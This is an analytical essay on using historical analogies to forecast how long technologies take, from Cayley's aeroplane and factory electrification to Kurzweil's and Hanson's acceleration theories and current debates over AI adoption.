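# Historical analogies for the pace of technological change

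## What is measured when we say a technology took fifty years

People who use historical analogies for the pace of technological change estimate how long one technology will take from how long another took. Someone with no good theory of how a new technology will develop can count the years that the aeroplane, the steam engine or the web took, and expect something similar. People now apply this reasoning above all to advanced artificial intelligence, but it works the same way for any invention. It depends on knowing how long the earlier technology took, which is hard to determine because the history of an invention usually has several reasonable starting points and end points.

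Five dates recur in such histories. The *first description* is the first clear account of what a device would do and how. *Technical feasibility* comes when the necessary science, parts and materials all exist, even if no one has put them together. The *first working version* performs the intended function, however poorly. The *first useful product* works well enough for people to pay for it or rely on it. *Wide use* begins when a stated share of a population has adopted the technology.

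The *foresight lag* is the time from the first clear description of a technology to the first working version. The *feasibility gap* is the time from when someone could first have built the technology to when someone did. The *adoption lag* is the time from the first working version to wide use, and it is meaningful only if the threshold for wide use is stated. The foresight lag and the feasibility gap usually overlap because both end with the first working version, so adding them counts some years twice.

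### The aeroplane

In 1799 the English baronet George Cayley engraved a silver disc with a flying machine that had a fixed wing, a fuselage and a tail. Earlier designers had wanted wings that would both lift and propel. Cayley separated the two jobs, as the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Sir George Cayley* explains, so that the wing gave lift and something else gave thrust. He published the principles in 1809 and 1810. In *On Aerial Navigation*, he calculated that a machine weighing 200 pounds with its pilot, carried on 200 square feet of wing, would stay up at 35 feet per second if pulled forward with a force of 21 pounds. The Wright brothers flew 120 feet under power in 1903. The foresight lag is therefore 93 years counting from 1810, or 104 counting from the silver disc.

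Cayley lacked an engine, which he called a "first mover", that was light enough for its power. Petrol engines that might have worked date from about 1885, which gives a feasibility gap of about 18 years. But that date depends on a judgement about how light the engine had to be. Someone who thinks only the engines of the late 1890s would have worked gets a gap of about five years.

Cayley would have dated feasibility to 1809. He reckoned that a one-horsepower steam engine built from thin tubes, with fuel and water for an hour, would weigh about 160 pounds, and he expected flight "soon". The figures in his paper do not support this. A pull of 21 pounds at 35 feet per second takes 735 foot-pounds per second, or about 1.3 horsepower, and a steam engine of that power would have weighed over 200 pounds, more than he had allowed for the whole machine and its pilot. He was also encouraged by a report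 that a Viennese watchmaker named Degen had raised himself into the air by muscle power, but the report omitted the balloon that held up most of Degen's weight. So even the person who understood the problem best could be wrong by most of a century about whether the parts existed.

The first useful aeroplane is not much easier to date. The US Post Office ran its own airmail service from 1918, but Kruggel, in *Air Travel*, describes the early airliners as noisy, cold and unable to cross mountains. He credits the DC-3 with halving the cost of flying and making airlines profitable by the late 1930s. The first useful product therefore came 15 years after the Wrights' first flight if we count airmail, or more than 30 if we count only passenger travel.

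Wide use has no natural date. The US Postal Service gives 1955 as the first year more people in the United States travelled by air than by train. Time's *U.S. Airline Policy* (1955) reported that people in the industry still expected to overtake the railways "a few years hence", so air travel may have passed rail slightly later, or the two sources may be counting different things. Either way, the comparison is of journeys, and a small number of business travellers made a great many of them. Surveys instead measure how many people fly. *A4A Air Travel Survey Key Findings* (2025), from the US airlines' trade body, Airlines for America, reports that 63% of American adults had flown at least once by 1977, but only 25% had flown in the previous twelve months. That yearly share was 49% in 2023 and 52% in 2024.

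| Interval | From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight lag | Cayley's paper, 1810 | Wright Flyer, 1903 | 93 |
| Feasibility gap | Light engines, about 1885 | Wright Flyer, 1903 | about 18 |
| Adoption lag (air travellers outnumber rail travellers in the US) | Wright Flyer, 1903 | 1955, perhaps a little later | 52 or more |
| Adoption lag (half of US adults have ever flown) | Wright Flyer, 1903 | 1977 or earlier | 74 at most |
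| Adoption lag (half of US adults fly in a given year) | Wright Flyer, 1903 | 2024 | 121 |

All of these are correct answers to how long the aeroplane took, and so is "fifty years", for two unrelated reasons. Cayley's glider carried his coachman 900 feet across a Yorkshire valley in 1853, half a century before the Wrights' powered flight, and air travel overtook rail about half a century after that flight.

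The longer figures also have causes that have little to do with engineering. From 1938 the federal government controlled American air fares and routes, and Kruggel says that it kept fares high to please airline investors and employees' unions until Congress deregulated the industry in 1978. It is hard to say how many years this added, but a forecaster who applies the 121-year figure to another technology is including the effect of American fare regulation in the prediction.

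### When a wait begins, and what ends it

Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, argues in *When should we be surprised that an invention took "so long"?* (The Roots of Progress, 2022) that an invention must meet two conditions before anyone can be said to be waiting for it. First, it must be technically possible, which depends on scientific foundations (no antibiotics before the germ theory), components (no aeroplane before the internal combustion engine), materials (no skyscrapers before cheap steel girders) and manufacturing methods (such as precision machining for gears and bearings). Second, it must have a market, meaning that someone can make it at a price that someone else will pay. Korean printers had movable type before Gutenberg, but it did not catch on, in Crawford's view because there was no market for it.

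Crawford starts counting only when both conditions hold, and even then he does not expect the invention to appear at once. Somebody has to have the idea, find the money and time, and work through the failures. How long that takes depends on how much research is going on, how quickly researchers hear of each other's work, how large the market looks, and whether society disapproves of the attempt. Crawford therefore considers a wait of some years normal for a recent invention, several decades for one from the eighteenth or nineteenth century, and centuries for anything earlier.

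Crawford's wait is close to the feasibility gap, but it starts later if the market comes later, and it ends at a practical invention, not a mere prototype. His examples don't follow this definition. The fifty-odd years between the Newcomen and Watt steam engines run from one useful product to a better one. The gap between Faraday's work on electromagnetism and Edison's on electric power starts from a scientific discovery, and the few years between the smartphone and the ride-hailing app start from a component. It is hard to judge from such different intervals how long a normal wait is.

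The starting date can also move when historians learn more. Crawford used to find it surprising that navies had no proper system of flag signals until the late 1700s, since flags are simple and the need was obvious. Then the historian Anton Howes pointed out that a distant ship could read the flags only through a telescope, which made the apparent wait much shorter. Crawford says he can't immediately think of a gap that his model fails to explain. One reader objected that a model able to explain every delay may not be falsifiable. The objection has some force, because with enough possible missing parts and missing customers, one can usually find something that was not ready. The model's conditions are still a useful checklist before calling any wait long.

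Crawford insists on a practical invention because first versions tend to be bad. Korzekwa (2022) collected examples in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, a post for the research group AI Impacts. The first ship to cross the Atlantic under steam power was slower than a fast sailing ship. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took a whole day to send a couple of short sentences and failed for good after three weeks. The first aeroplane to cross the Atlantic took the shortest reasonable route and crash-landed in Ireland. The first apparatus for purifying penicillin did not make enough to save the first patient. The first laser did not produce a spot bright enough to photograph for publication.

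Korzekwa's explanation is that the easiest way to reach a milestone is to improve the one quality it requires at the expense of the others. Engineers who wanted a First World War bomber to cross the Atlantic needed range and could give up its ability to carry bombs. Theodore Maiman built the first laser while his competitors pursued designs that had clearer practical value but were much harder to get right. The nuclear weapon is Korzekwa's clearest exception. The Manhattan Project needed a usable weapon quickly, in secret, and from very scarce material, so its scientists solved many of the practical problems before they tested anything.

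After a poor start, improvement is often fast. Korzekwa estimates that the highest intensity of artificial light doubled about every ten years between 1800 and 1945, and about every six months for over fifteen years after the laser appeared in 1960. Surgeons were using lasers on eyes within 18 months. Passenger aviation took decades to reach a comparable point, so the time between a technology working and becoming useful also has no standard length. Korzekwa says that he has not tested these patterns statistically and that his sample favours technologies with clear measures of progress. He thinks it about 50% likely that at least one of his four patterns is mostly wrong. His examples of bad first versions are still concrete enough to serve as a warning. A forecast that a technology will "arrive" in thirty years may refer to a machine that barely works or to one that people use, and the two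 can be decades apart.

### Arguing from one wait to another

A historical analogy about timing follows the general form of analogical argument described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013). The argument starts from two cases, a source and a target, that people already accept as alike in some ways. It adds one more fact about the source and concludes that the same fact, or a close counterpart, holds for the target.

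Suppose we compare the aeroplane (the source) with a technology whose principles have been published but which nobody has built (the target). Both were soundly described before a working version existed. The aeroplane's foresight lag was 93 years, so we conclude that the new technology will take about as long. The premises do not guarantee this conclusion, and the similarity may be irrelevant to it.

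The logician George Joyce wrote in 1936 that an inference by analogy depends entirely on a causal connection between the shared property and the inferred one, and the philosopher Mary Hesse later made a similar requirement part of her theory of analogy. For the aeroplane, the lack of a suitable engine fairly clearly caused most of the 93-year wait. If such an engine is dated to 1885, Cayley and his successors spent 75 of those years without one. The 93-year figure therefore applies only to a technology that lacks some component of similar difficulty. If all the parts already exist, the new technology is in the position of the aeroplane in 1885, and the relevant figure is 18 years.

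The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that Hesse's requirement of a known cause is too strict, because a strong statistical correlation can also support an analogy. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning, based on twelve properties that lightning shared with laboratory electricity. For waits, the equivalent would be a stable pattern across many inventions. A forecaster can then take an average or a frequency from a *reference class*, the set of past cases that seem to be of the right kind, instead of arguing from the aeroplane alone. The forecaster still has to assume something about causes, but the assumption is now that whatever delayed those inventions, on average, will continue to operate, rather than that the same thing will delay this one. Someone also still has to decide which inventions belong in the set.

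A causal story can also mislead. John Norton's *The Material Theory of Induction* describes how physicists saw that heat flows from hot places to cold ones, as a fluid would, and concluded that it was a substance that could not be created or destroyed. Others reasoned that light, being a wave, needed a medium, as sound does. Both analogies rested on a plausible causal connection, and only new facts showed that they were wrong. Norton thinks no general rule separates good analogies from bad ones, and that each needs a particular fact about the two cases to warrant it. For an analogy about timing, that fact would be a shared bottleneck, which is often unknown until someone has got past it.

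A modest claim, such as that a technology "may well take decades", needs much less support from the example of the aeroplane than a claim that it will take 93 years. Sometimes an analogy can show only that a long wait should be taken seriously.

Many of the forecasts at issue concern a *transformative technology*, one whose effect on society is comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The wording comes from Holden Karnofsky's 2016 definition of transformative AI. Common usage is looser, and *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) proposed three levels to make it more precise. Nuclear weapons were "narrowly transformative" because they permanently changed warfare but not most of life. Electricity and the internal combustion engine were "transformative" because they changed most of life. Only change on the scale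 of those two revolutions is "radically transformative", which is the level the definition above describes.

By that standard, neither the aeroplane nor electricity qualifies. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone find no clear evidence that any single technology has produced such a change alone; clusters of technologies, together with other social factors, seem to have produced it. This leaves almost no past cases of the right size to reason from. People who use analogies to estimate when a transformative technology will arrive nearly always choose lesser inventions, and so assume that the size of a technology's effects makes little difference to how long it takes.

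Some people conclude from the historical record that major technologies take decades, and expect the next one to do the same. Others think the waits have been getting shorter, so they expect a shorter one next time. Still others think the waits vary too much, and for reasons too specific to each case, for anyone to predict dates from history.

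## The view that major technologies take decades

People who expect major technologies to take decades are mostly thinking about what happens after the invention. A new device changes little until many people have bought it, learned to use it and rearranged their work around it. On this view, adoption takes at least twenty years and often fifty, however good the device is, and people who have just watched an impressive demonstration nearly always forget to allow for that time.

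The way people write history may encourage readers to mistake the date of an invention for the date when it began to matter. In the chapter *Invention* of *The Shock of the Old*, the historian David Edgerton complains that English speakers since the Second World War have come to treat technology and invention as almost the same thing. Their histories concentrate on what was new at each date. Thomas Edison started selling electric power in 1882, but *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) reports that steam engines still supplied around 80% of the power that drove American factory machinery at the turn of the century. For most factories, 1882 is too early a start for the electric age by twenty years or more.

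Edgerton also argues that old industries keep inventing after a new one appears. General Motors and Ford were the largest private spenders on research at the end of the twentieth century, and engineers kept improving the steam locomotive for decades after 1945. This is another reason to expect slow adoption, since a new technology often has to outperform an older one that is still improving.

### Why electric motors took forty years to change factories

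The main worked example for this view comes from Paul David (1990), an economic historian at Stanford. Economists at the time were puzzled that computers had done so little for productivity. David pointed out that Intel's first memory chip and microprocessor (1969 and 1970) were only about 20 years old, as the electric lamp and the first central power stations (1879 and 1881) had been in 1900. Electric motors supplied about 5% of the driving power in factories in 1900, and took roughly two more decades to reach half.

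Devine's history, which David drew on, describes how factories worked in the meantime. In a steam-powered plant, one engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the power from these to shorter shafts, and from those to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafting. Because one engine drove every machine, owners built multi-storey factories around it, as the History News Network notes in a summary of David's argument. All the shafts and belts turned from morning to night, even if only a few machines were working. Estimates of the share of the engine's power used just to turn the shafting ranged from a third to three quarters.

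Factories began using electric motors in about 1883. Most early buyers replaced the engine with a motor and kept the shafts, belts and pulleys. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms this way. Devine says owners did not regard this as a half-measure, because they knew the old system well and had to replace only the engine. Electricity could bring in cheap power from a distant river, and motors suited small workshops, whose steam engines were inefficient. But large plants without cheap water power usually found steam cheaper.

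In the 1890s some firms began to divide their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. The General Electric works at Schenectady had 43 motors in perhaps 40 shops. A foreman could now stop one group without stopping the rest, and firms typically saved 20 to 25% of their coal. Fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3% of production costs, so this saved less than 1% of total costs, and coal savings alone gave owners no strong reason to switch quickly.

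The bigger gains came from giving every machine its own motor. Most engineers in the 1890s advised against this except for the largest machines. Machines in a group rarely all ran at full power together, so they could share a fairly small motor. Separate motors each had to be big enough for their machine's heaviest load, so their total capacity was often five to seven times greater. But without the shafts, managers could arrange machines in the order the work passed through them and run overhead cranes anywhere in the building. Roofs no longer had to carry tons of metal, so new buildings could be lighter and cheaper. In 1901 Francis Crocker, an engineering professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports that they often got 20 or 30% more output from the same floor space, machines and workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have put in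 motors even if they had used several times as much power as the shafts.

Most of the benefit of electrification came from the layout of the factory, and a multi-storey mill built around a steam engine had the wrong layout. An owner whose mill still made money was reluctant to knock it down, and some never did. Devine heard from a man who had worked in a Maine shoe factory where an electric motor turned the old line shafts until 1962.

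Each step therefore lasted years. From 1883 until the mid-1890s, factories usually just replaced the engine with a motor. Group drive spread from the early 1890s and remained a major form through the First World War. A few firms had tried separate motors before 1900, and by 1904 most observers expected them to replace group drive for large tools. But an engineer was still vigorously defending group drive in 1926. Electric motors supplied under 5% of factory driving power in 1899, 25% in 1909, about half by 1920 and 78% in 1929. If wide use means half of driving power, the adoption lag was about 37 years, from 1883 to 1920.

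Productivity followed the same timetable. Output per hour worked in American manufacturing rose by 1.3% a year before 1919 and by 3.1% a year afterwards. Output per unit of capital, which had halved since 1879, began to rise again. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) attributes this acceleration to the new kind of factory that manufacturers built around electric power. The American labour market was also changing in those years and the 1920s were a boom, so electric power may not explain all of the acceleration.

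### From a working product to wide use

In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks people make bad predictions because they jump between processes that run at very different speeds. A new research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer. Hype can take an idea from obscurity to bus advertisements within months. Going from a well-engineered product to mass adoption usually takes twenty years or more. Reshaping the world economy takes over fifty years of continuous deployment at scale, which Brooks compares to a human lifetime, and he suggests the match is not a coincidence. If the three slower processes ran one after another, the economy would change some eighty or ninety years after the original idea, though Brooks doesn't add them up himself.

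Brooks's example of long research is the neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published the first computational models of neurons in 1943, a standard version emerged around 1960, and neural networks became the dominant method for labelling images only in 2012. Large language models came about a decade later. Brooks puts the whole span at sixty years, which is right counting from 1960, but it is closer to eighty counting from 1943.

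Brooks estimates that even software takes twenty years to be adopted, although another copy costs nothing to make and the computers are often already there. He attributes the delay to customers, some of whom wait to see how a program works out for others, while some don't want to change how they do business. The operating system Unix dates from 1969 and its free version, Linux, from 1991. Within five years every computer science graduate student had heard of Linux, but Microsoft did not adopt it until 2012. Microsoft sold the dominant rival system and had more reason than anyone to hold out, so 2012 is a rather late endpoint for measuring how long adoption took.

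Hardware is slower still. Brooks first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a motorway near Munich in 1987, and he rode in a forerunner of Waymo's driverless taxis in 2012. When he wrote his essay, after mid-2025, Waymo had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a tiny number compared with the city's ordinary cars.

Brooks argues from a handful of cases that he picked himself. The UK Energy Research Centre (UKERC) tried to be more systematic, and in December 2015 it published a review of 14 innovations. These took an average of 39 years to go from invention to widespread commercialisation, according to *It takes long from invention to commercialization* (Gopalakrishnan, 2017). UKERC describes the review as a draft in *A review of the evidence on the time taken for new technologies*. The final version, *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors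 take?* (Gross, Hanna and colleagues, 2018), covers 13 innovations and gives a median of 32 years.

In the final version, the period measured generally starts with the first laboratory test of a prototype. It ends when the number of units in use, or the installed capacity of a type of power station, first reaches 20% of its highest level to date.

| Technology | Market | Invention | On the market | 20% of peak use | Total years |
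|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCD television | World | 1988 | 1993 | 2008 | 20 |
| Cash machine | UK | 1964 | 1971 | 1986 | 22 |
| LED light | UK | 1992 | 2002 | not by 2016 | over 24 |
| Video recorder | UK | 1956 | 1975 | 1983 | 27 |
| Lithium-ion battery | World | 1979 | 1991 | 2006 | 27 |
| Mobile phone | US | 1970 | 1983 | 1999 | 29 |
| Compact fluorescent bulb | UK | 1976 | 1981 | 2008 | 32 |
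| Nuclear power | France | 1941 | 1959 | 1980 | 39 |
| Wind power | Denmark | 1957 | 1979 | 1997 | 40 |
| Cathode-ray television | US | 1912 | 1938 | 1956 | 44 |
| Combined-cycle gas turbine | UK | 1949 | 1990 | 1995 | 46 |
| Solar power | Germany | 1954 | 1991 | 2009 | 55 |
| Car | US | 1885 | 1908 | 1954 | 69 |

Products that replaced something similar took a median of 27 years, compared with 35.5 years for products that had to create a market. Gross and colleagues think the difference is probably real, because a replacement can use existing infrastructure and institutions, but they warn that the sample is small.

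Some of the totals depend heavily on the threshold for widespread use. The car's 69 years surprised the researchers, since Americans took to it quickly in the early twentieth century. But the number of American household vehicles kept growing with population and incomes until it reached 258 million in 2014. The threshold was a fifth of that peak, which put the date at 1954, when 53 million were on the road. If Americans buy still more cars, the date will move later and the car's total will increase. The draft used other thresholds. In *Innovation in energy*, his slides on that version, Robert Gross counted a type of power station as widespread when it produced 20% of a country's electricity, and the four types had a median of 50 years. Measured against their own peak capacity, they had a median of 43.

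The researchers recorded the LED light as taking 24 years to reach widespread use, but in 2016 it still made up only 0.6% of the bulbs in British homes. The true figure must be higher, and could raise the median of the whole sample to as much as 39 years.

### The same argument about AI

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the current case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count even electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They argue that AI will spread as those did, through people and institutions that take time to adjust, so its large economic effects will take decades.

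They separate invention, innovation and diffusion, which each have their own pace. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan illustrates the three stages with software. A large language model is an invention. A code editor built on it is an innovation, a usable product. Diffusion starts when individuals make simple apps with the editor, and goes further as people adapt what they do to what it allows. He sees a big gap between models and products, and warns that tests of a model don't show whether a product built on it is useful. Invention can therefore progress very fast while diffusion remains slow.

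*AI as Normal Technology* argues that diffusion is slowest where mistakes can do serious harm. It says that use in safety-critical work lags decades behind what the technology can do, because organisations, institutions and regulators limit the speed of change. These limits slow adoption, as the multi-storey mill does in David's story. A hospital can buy a program in an afternoon, but it may need years to decide who checks the output and who is liable when it is wrong.

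Narayanan and Kapoor extended their argument in May 2025, writing that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) is "not a milestone", because no threshold of capability will bring sudden effects. They published a companion guide to their original essay that September and are expanding the essay into a book.

### Slow adoption is not slow invention

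Nearly all of this evidence concerns the adoption lag. David and Devine start from lamps, power stations and motors that already worked, and Gross and colleagues start from a prototype. None of them measures the wait for the first working version, which can be short even when adoption is slow. Alan Campbell Swinton proposed an electronic television system in 1908, and Gross and colleagues date Boris Rosing's cathode-ray display to 1912. The foresight lag was four years, and American households then took another 44 to reach the review's threshold. For solar power, the adoption figure leaves out a much longer period, since physicists had established the photovoltaic effect in the late 1870s, about 75 years before the review's count begins.

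So a forecaster who cites the 39-year average to show that an unbuilt machine is 39 years away has used the wrong interval. Only Brooks's first time scale applies to unbuilt machines. He puts it at "ten to twenty years" for a new idea but warns that some ideas take far longer.

The average is also a poor guide to any single technology. The totals run from 20 years to 69, and only three of the 13 fall within five years of 39. The individual stages vary even more. The video recorder took eight years from going on sale to reaching the threshold, while the car took 46. Regulation can matter as much as engineering. European rules restricted the use of gas in power stations from 1975 to 1990, and British gas turbines reached the threshold within five years of entering the market in 1990. Experts who disagree about speed can cite the same case. Gross and colleagues report that Benjamin Sovacool,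 who thinks energy transitions can be quick, uses French nuclear power as an example. In their own table it took 39 years, but 18 of those passed before the first commercial plant.

The factory story may not carry over to other technologies either. In that story, factories were slow to electrify because their expensive buildings were the wrong shape, so a technology that fits into existing offices or phones should spread faster. Greenstein (1994) found in *Did Computer Technology Diffuse Quickly?* that the average mainframe computer in use between 1968 and 1983 was never more than six or seven years behind the best available. In *Computer and Dynamo*, an earlier version of his paper, David stressed that a transition like electrification depends on accidents and on the path it has already taken, and he did not offer electrification as a timetable.

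People who hold this view have a good answer on mainframes. Greenstein studied why firms' results improved long after computers did, and found that slow purchasing of new hardware was not the cause. David's account would predict this, because buying the machine was never the slow part. But the finding does count against Brooks's rule if the rule is about how soon people acquire a technology.

Defenders of this view can reply to the wide spread that they claim only that major technologies take decades, and the fastest case in the table took two. The table also measures the time to reach only a fifth of peak use, which is far short of a changed economy. And Gross and colleagues deliberately left out failures. Edgerton makes the same complaint about the history of invention in general, which covers only some of the technologies that later succeeded. Averages from such a record make the typical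 wait look shorter than it was, because inventions that never caught on have no finishing date. This reply seems right to me for adoption, though thirteen cases are few, and most of them are things that people had to manufacture and sell one at a time.

Proponents of this view mostly accept the distinction between invention and adoption, and Narayanan and Kapoor build their argument on it. For jobs, growth and the way people live, the date of the first working version matters less than the decades after it. Slow adoption offers little reassurance to someone worried about what a single laboratory could do with a new machine on the day it works.

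A reader asked Brooks whether the cycles were getting shorter, so that something that once took fifty years might now take ten. Brooks called this the "this time is different" mistake and attributed it to a wish to live in a special age. In *AI is not normal technology* (2026), a critic on the forum LessWrong makes a similar accusation against the other side, suspecting that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Neither remark is evidence about how long technologies take. Finding out whether adoption has sped up requires data on many technologies over a long period, such as the data the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn have collected, and people who expect shorter waits think the data support them.

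## The view that change accelerates and past waits are too long a guide

A wait of 39 years is a good guide to the next one only if the world keeps developing at the same speed. People who expect shorter waits think it will develop faster. Some cite data on how quickly people adopted individual inventions, but most cite broader totals, such as the world's output of power, computation or goods. They find that these totals have grown faster and faster, so they expect the same amount of progress to take less time in future. If they are right, a forecaster should shorten every past wait before applying it to a new technology, though they disagree about how much.

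### Henry Adams and the coal curve

In *A Law of Acceleration*, the American historian Henry Adams (1904) used coal to measure social progress. He estimated that the useful power the world got from coal had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, partly because each ton yielded three or four times as much power by 1900. He checked this against ocean steamers. In 1905 a passenger could cross the ocean on a steamer with 30,000 horsepower, and halving that figure for every ten years back gives 234 horsepower for 1835, which Adams thought accurate enough. He thought that if progress continued at this pace, Americans alive in 2000 would control "unlimited power".

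He had no such statistics for the years before 1820. He suggested that progress had doubled every 25 or 50 years in the eighteenth century, and said the exact period mattered little once people admitted the acceleration. He then extended the law back to the stone arrowhead, so he was basing a law about all of human history on sixty years of coal figures.

In 1909 Adams went further and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by or before 2025, as Fisher and Severini (2025) describe in *Making AI Inevitable*. Steady doubling never reaches infinity. A quantity that doubles every ten years is about a thousand times larger after a century. Adams got his date from a different rule, in which each phase of history lasts for the square root of the previous phase's length in years. He gave the mechanical phase 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. The next phase would then last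 about 17 years and the one after it about four, so the series would reach its limit in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted until 2000 instead, the same calculation ends in about 2025. Adams had no measurements to support the square roots. In 1904 he had used a similar rule because it was "simple and convenient", and admitted that any other formula would do as well.

The year 2025 has passed without infinite progress, and the coal trend did not hold either. Doubling every ten years would have multiplied coal power about 4,000 times between 1900 and 2020, but the world now mines only a little over ten times as much coal as it did in 1900. Even if each ton yields five times the power, coal power has grown only about fifty times. Adams had found a real trend that had lasted sixty years, but relying on it led him to the wrong conclusions about the next hundred.

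Adams did not keep to this forecast. Before 1893 he had assumed that steamers would reach a limit and coal would run short, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *Is energy the god of progress?*. By 1910 he was arguing that civilisation was running down as its energy dissipated, according to Burich's *Henry Adams, the Second Law of Thermodynamics, and the Course of History* (1987). In less than twenty years he had expected growth to level off, then to explode, then to decay, and he thought much the same history supported each forecast.

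### Kurzweil's succession of S-curves

One defence of Adams is that he followed coal past the point where other technologies took over. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made this kind of replacement central to his theory. He accepts that any single technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly, then quickly, then levelling off as it approaches its limits. But as it nears those limits, engineers come under pressure to find a replacement, which starts its own S-curve. His main example, in an essay for the online magazine Edge, is computing, where engineers went from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and finally integrated circuits. Transistors arrived when engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes and still keep the vacuum.

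Kurzweil thinks each S-curve is steeper than the one before, so the whole series grows exponentially. He calls this the law of accelerating returns. Fisher and Severini note that he extends it back to the Big Bang and forward to the mid-2040s, when he expects human and artificial intelligence to merge.

He also argues that people's estimates are too long because they look at a short piece of an exponential curve, which is nearly straight, and extend it as a straight line. Psychologists have found a similar tendency in experiments. Kurzweil's example, in a talk summary published by the Long Now Foundation (2005), is the project to sequence the human genome in 15 years. At year ten, sceptics thought they had been proved right, but the project finished on schedule.

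In an interview with the Academy of Achievement, Kurzweil said people had told him that self-replicating nanotechnology was a hundred years away. He answered that it would take a hundred years at today's rate of progress but would actually take 25, which assumes that the rate doubles every ten years. If we count each decade at the rate it reaches by the end, the first decade brings 20 years of progress, the second brings 40, and the next five years bring another 40, for a total of 100. The same method gives roughly 20,000 years of progress in a century, the figure Kurzweil uses.

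Counting each decade at its final rate exaggerates the total. If the rate rises smoothly, a hundred years of progress at today's rate takes about 30 years, and a century brings a little under 15,000 years of such progress. A technology that would take fifty years at today's rate takes about 22. These corrections matter less than the assumption that all of technology has a single rate of progress, which nobody has a good way to measure.

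Theodore Modis, a physicist who makes forecasts with S-curves, objected that the series as a whole must level off too. The early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential. The standard S-curve, the logistic, falls below the matching exponential by a percentage equal to the share of its ceiling it has reached. At 10% of the ceiling the gap is only 10%, which is too small to detect in rough historical data. So a forecaster can learn very little from a long record of exponential growth about when the growth will stop.

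Kurzweil accepts that exponential trends end, but argues in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that the physical limits on computation are too remote to matter soon. Modis's method has a different weakness, because a forecaster who uses an S-curve has to guess the ceiling. His forecast that internet use would level off at about 72% was too low, as more than nine in ten American adults now go online. Neither man could tell from the early part of a curve where the ceiling was.

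The historian Michael Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, tried to show that the theory leads to absurdity. He assumed that each century's worth of change would take half as long as the last, and found that after 15 such cycles, about 27 years from the start, all the change of the twentieth century would fit into about eight hours. The argument works against a version of the theory in which the doubling time keeps shrinking, as the phases did in Adams's series. It is much less effective against a rate of change that doubles every ten years, because after 27 years it would be only about six and a half times higher. Kurzweil has not always made clear which version he means.

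Kurzweil's choice of examples is a more serious problem. The LessWrong post *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity Is Near* complains that he seems to have cherry-picked them and leaves out the many technologies that violate his law. A commenter replied that the complaint needed specific cases. Airliners are one, since passengers today cross the Atlantic no faster than they did in the 1960s. At an *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), Kurzweil defended his method by citing successes he had chosen himself, including his description in the 1980s of something like the web. Computing is strong evidence that one technology can replace another for a long time without a pause, and a forecaster estimating the wait for a faster chip should probably use it. But it is weak evidence about machines whose progress depends on something other than chips.

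### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks that growth has come in a few sudden jumps with long steady periods between them. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), he fitted curves to estimates of world economic output over two million years. Nobody recorded output for most of that time, but most people lived close to subsistence until recently, so economists can estimate output from population.

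Hanson found that three "modes" of growth described the data well. Within each, output doubled at fixed intervals. He added the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode for comparison.

| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed compared with previous mode | Doublings during the mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – | 16 |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times | 8.9 |
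| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 145 times | over 9.2 so far |

The surprising date for industry comes from the way Hanson joined the modes. He set total output at (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*), where *x* is the output of the old mode and *y* is the output of the new one. When *a* is 1, the formula is a simple sum, and higher values make the change more abrupt. The best fit for the change from hunting to farming was 2.4, which makes sense because farmers and hunters competed for the same land. For the change from farming to industry it was 0.094. Hanson suggests that farming and industry helped each other, so the transition was slow and reached its midpoint only in 2020.

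Hanson estimated the effect of one more jump by dividing the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years by each of the past ratios, which gives a next doubling time of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. An economy that doubled every two weeks would become about 67 million times larger in a year.

Hanson dated the jump to the next growth mode by assuming that each mode lasts for a similar number of doublings. If industry had lasted for only as many doublings as hunting or farming did, the next mode would have begun in 1976 or 1996. If industry lasts for 16 doublings, as brain growth did, the date is 2072. In his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson suggested machine intelligence as the likely cause, because human time and attention are the one thing the whole economy is always short of.

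The series contains 54 data points, but Hanson's estimate of the size of the next jump depends on three ratios. Two of those compare one human economy with another, but the third starts from the growth of animal brains. Only two of the 54 points are older than 10,000 BC, and he relies on them to estimate growth over nearly two million years of hunting. In a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, he called the data on the early eras "pretty poor".

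The forecast also depends heavily on the choice of formula. Hanson tried a simple sum of four exponentials, which fitted the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%. It has an extra mode between farming and industry, and its next doubling time could be anything from about three weeks to four years. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), an early announcement of the work, gave a range of one month to four years. In the 2008 article, Hanson put the current doubling time at 15 years and the past speed-ups at 60 to 250 times, and concluded that the economy would double every week to every month. Dividing 15 years by those speed-ups gives three weeks to three months.

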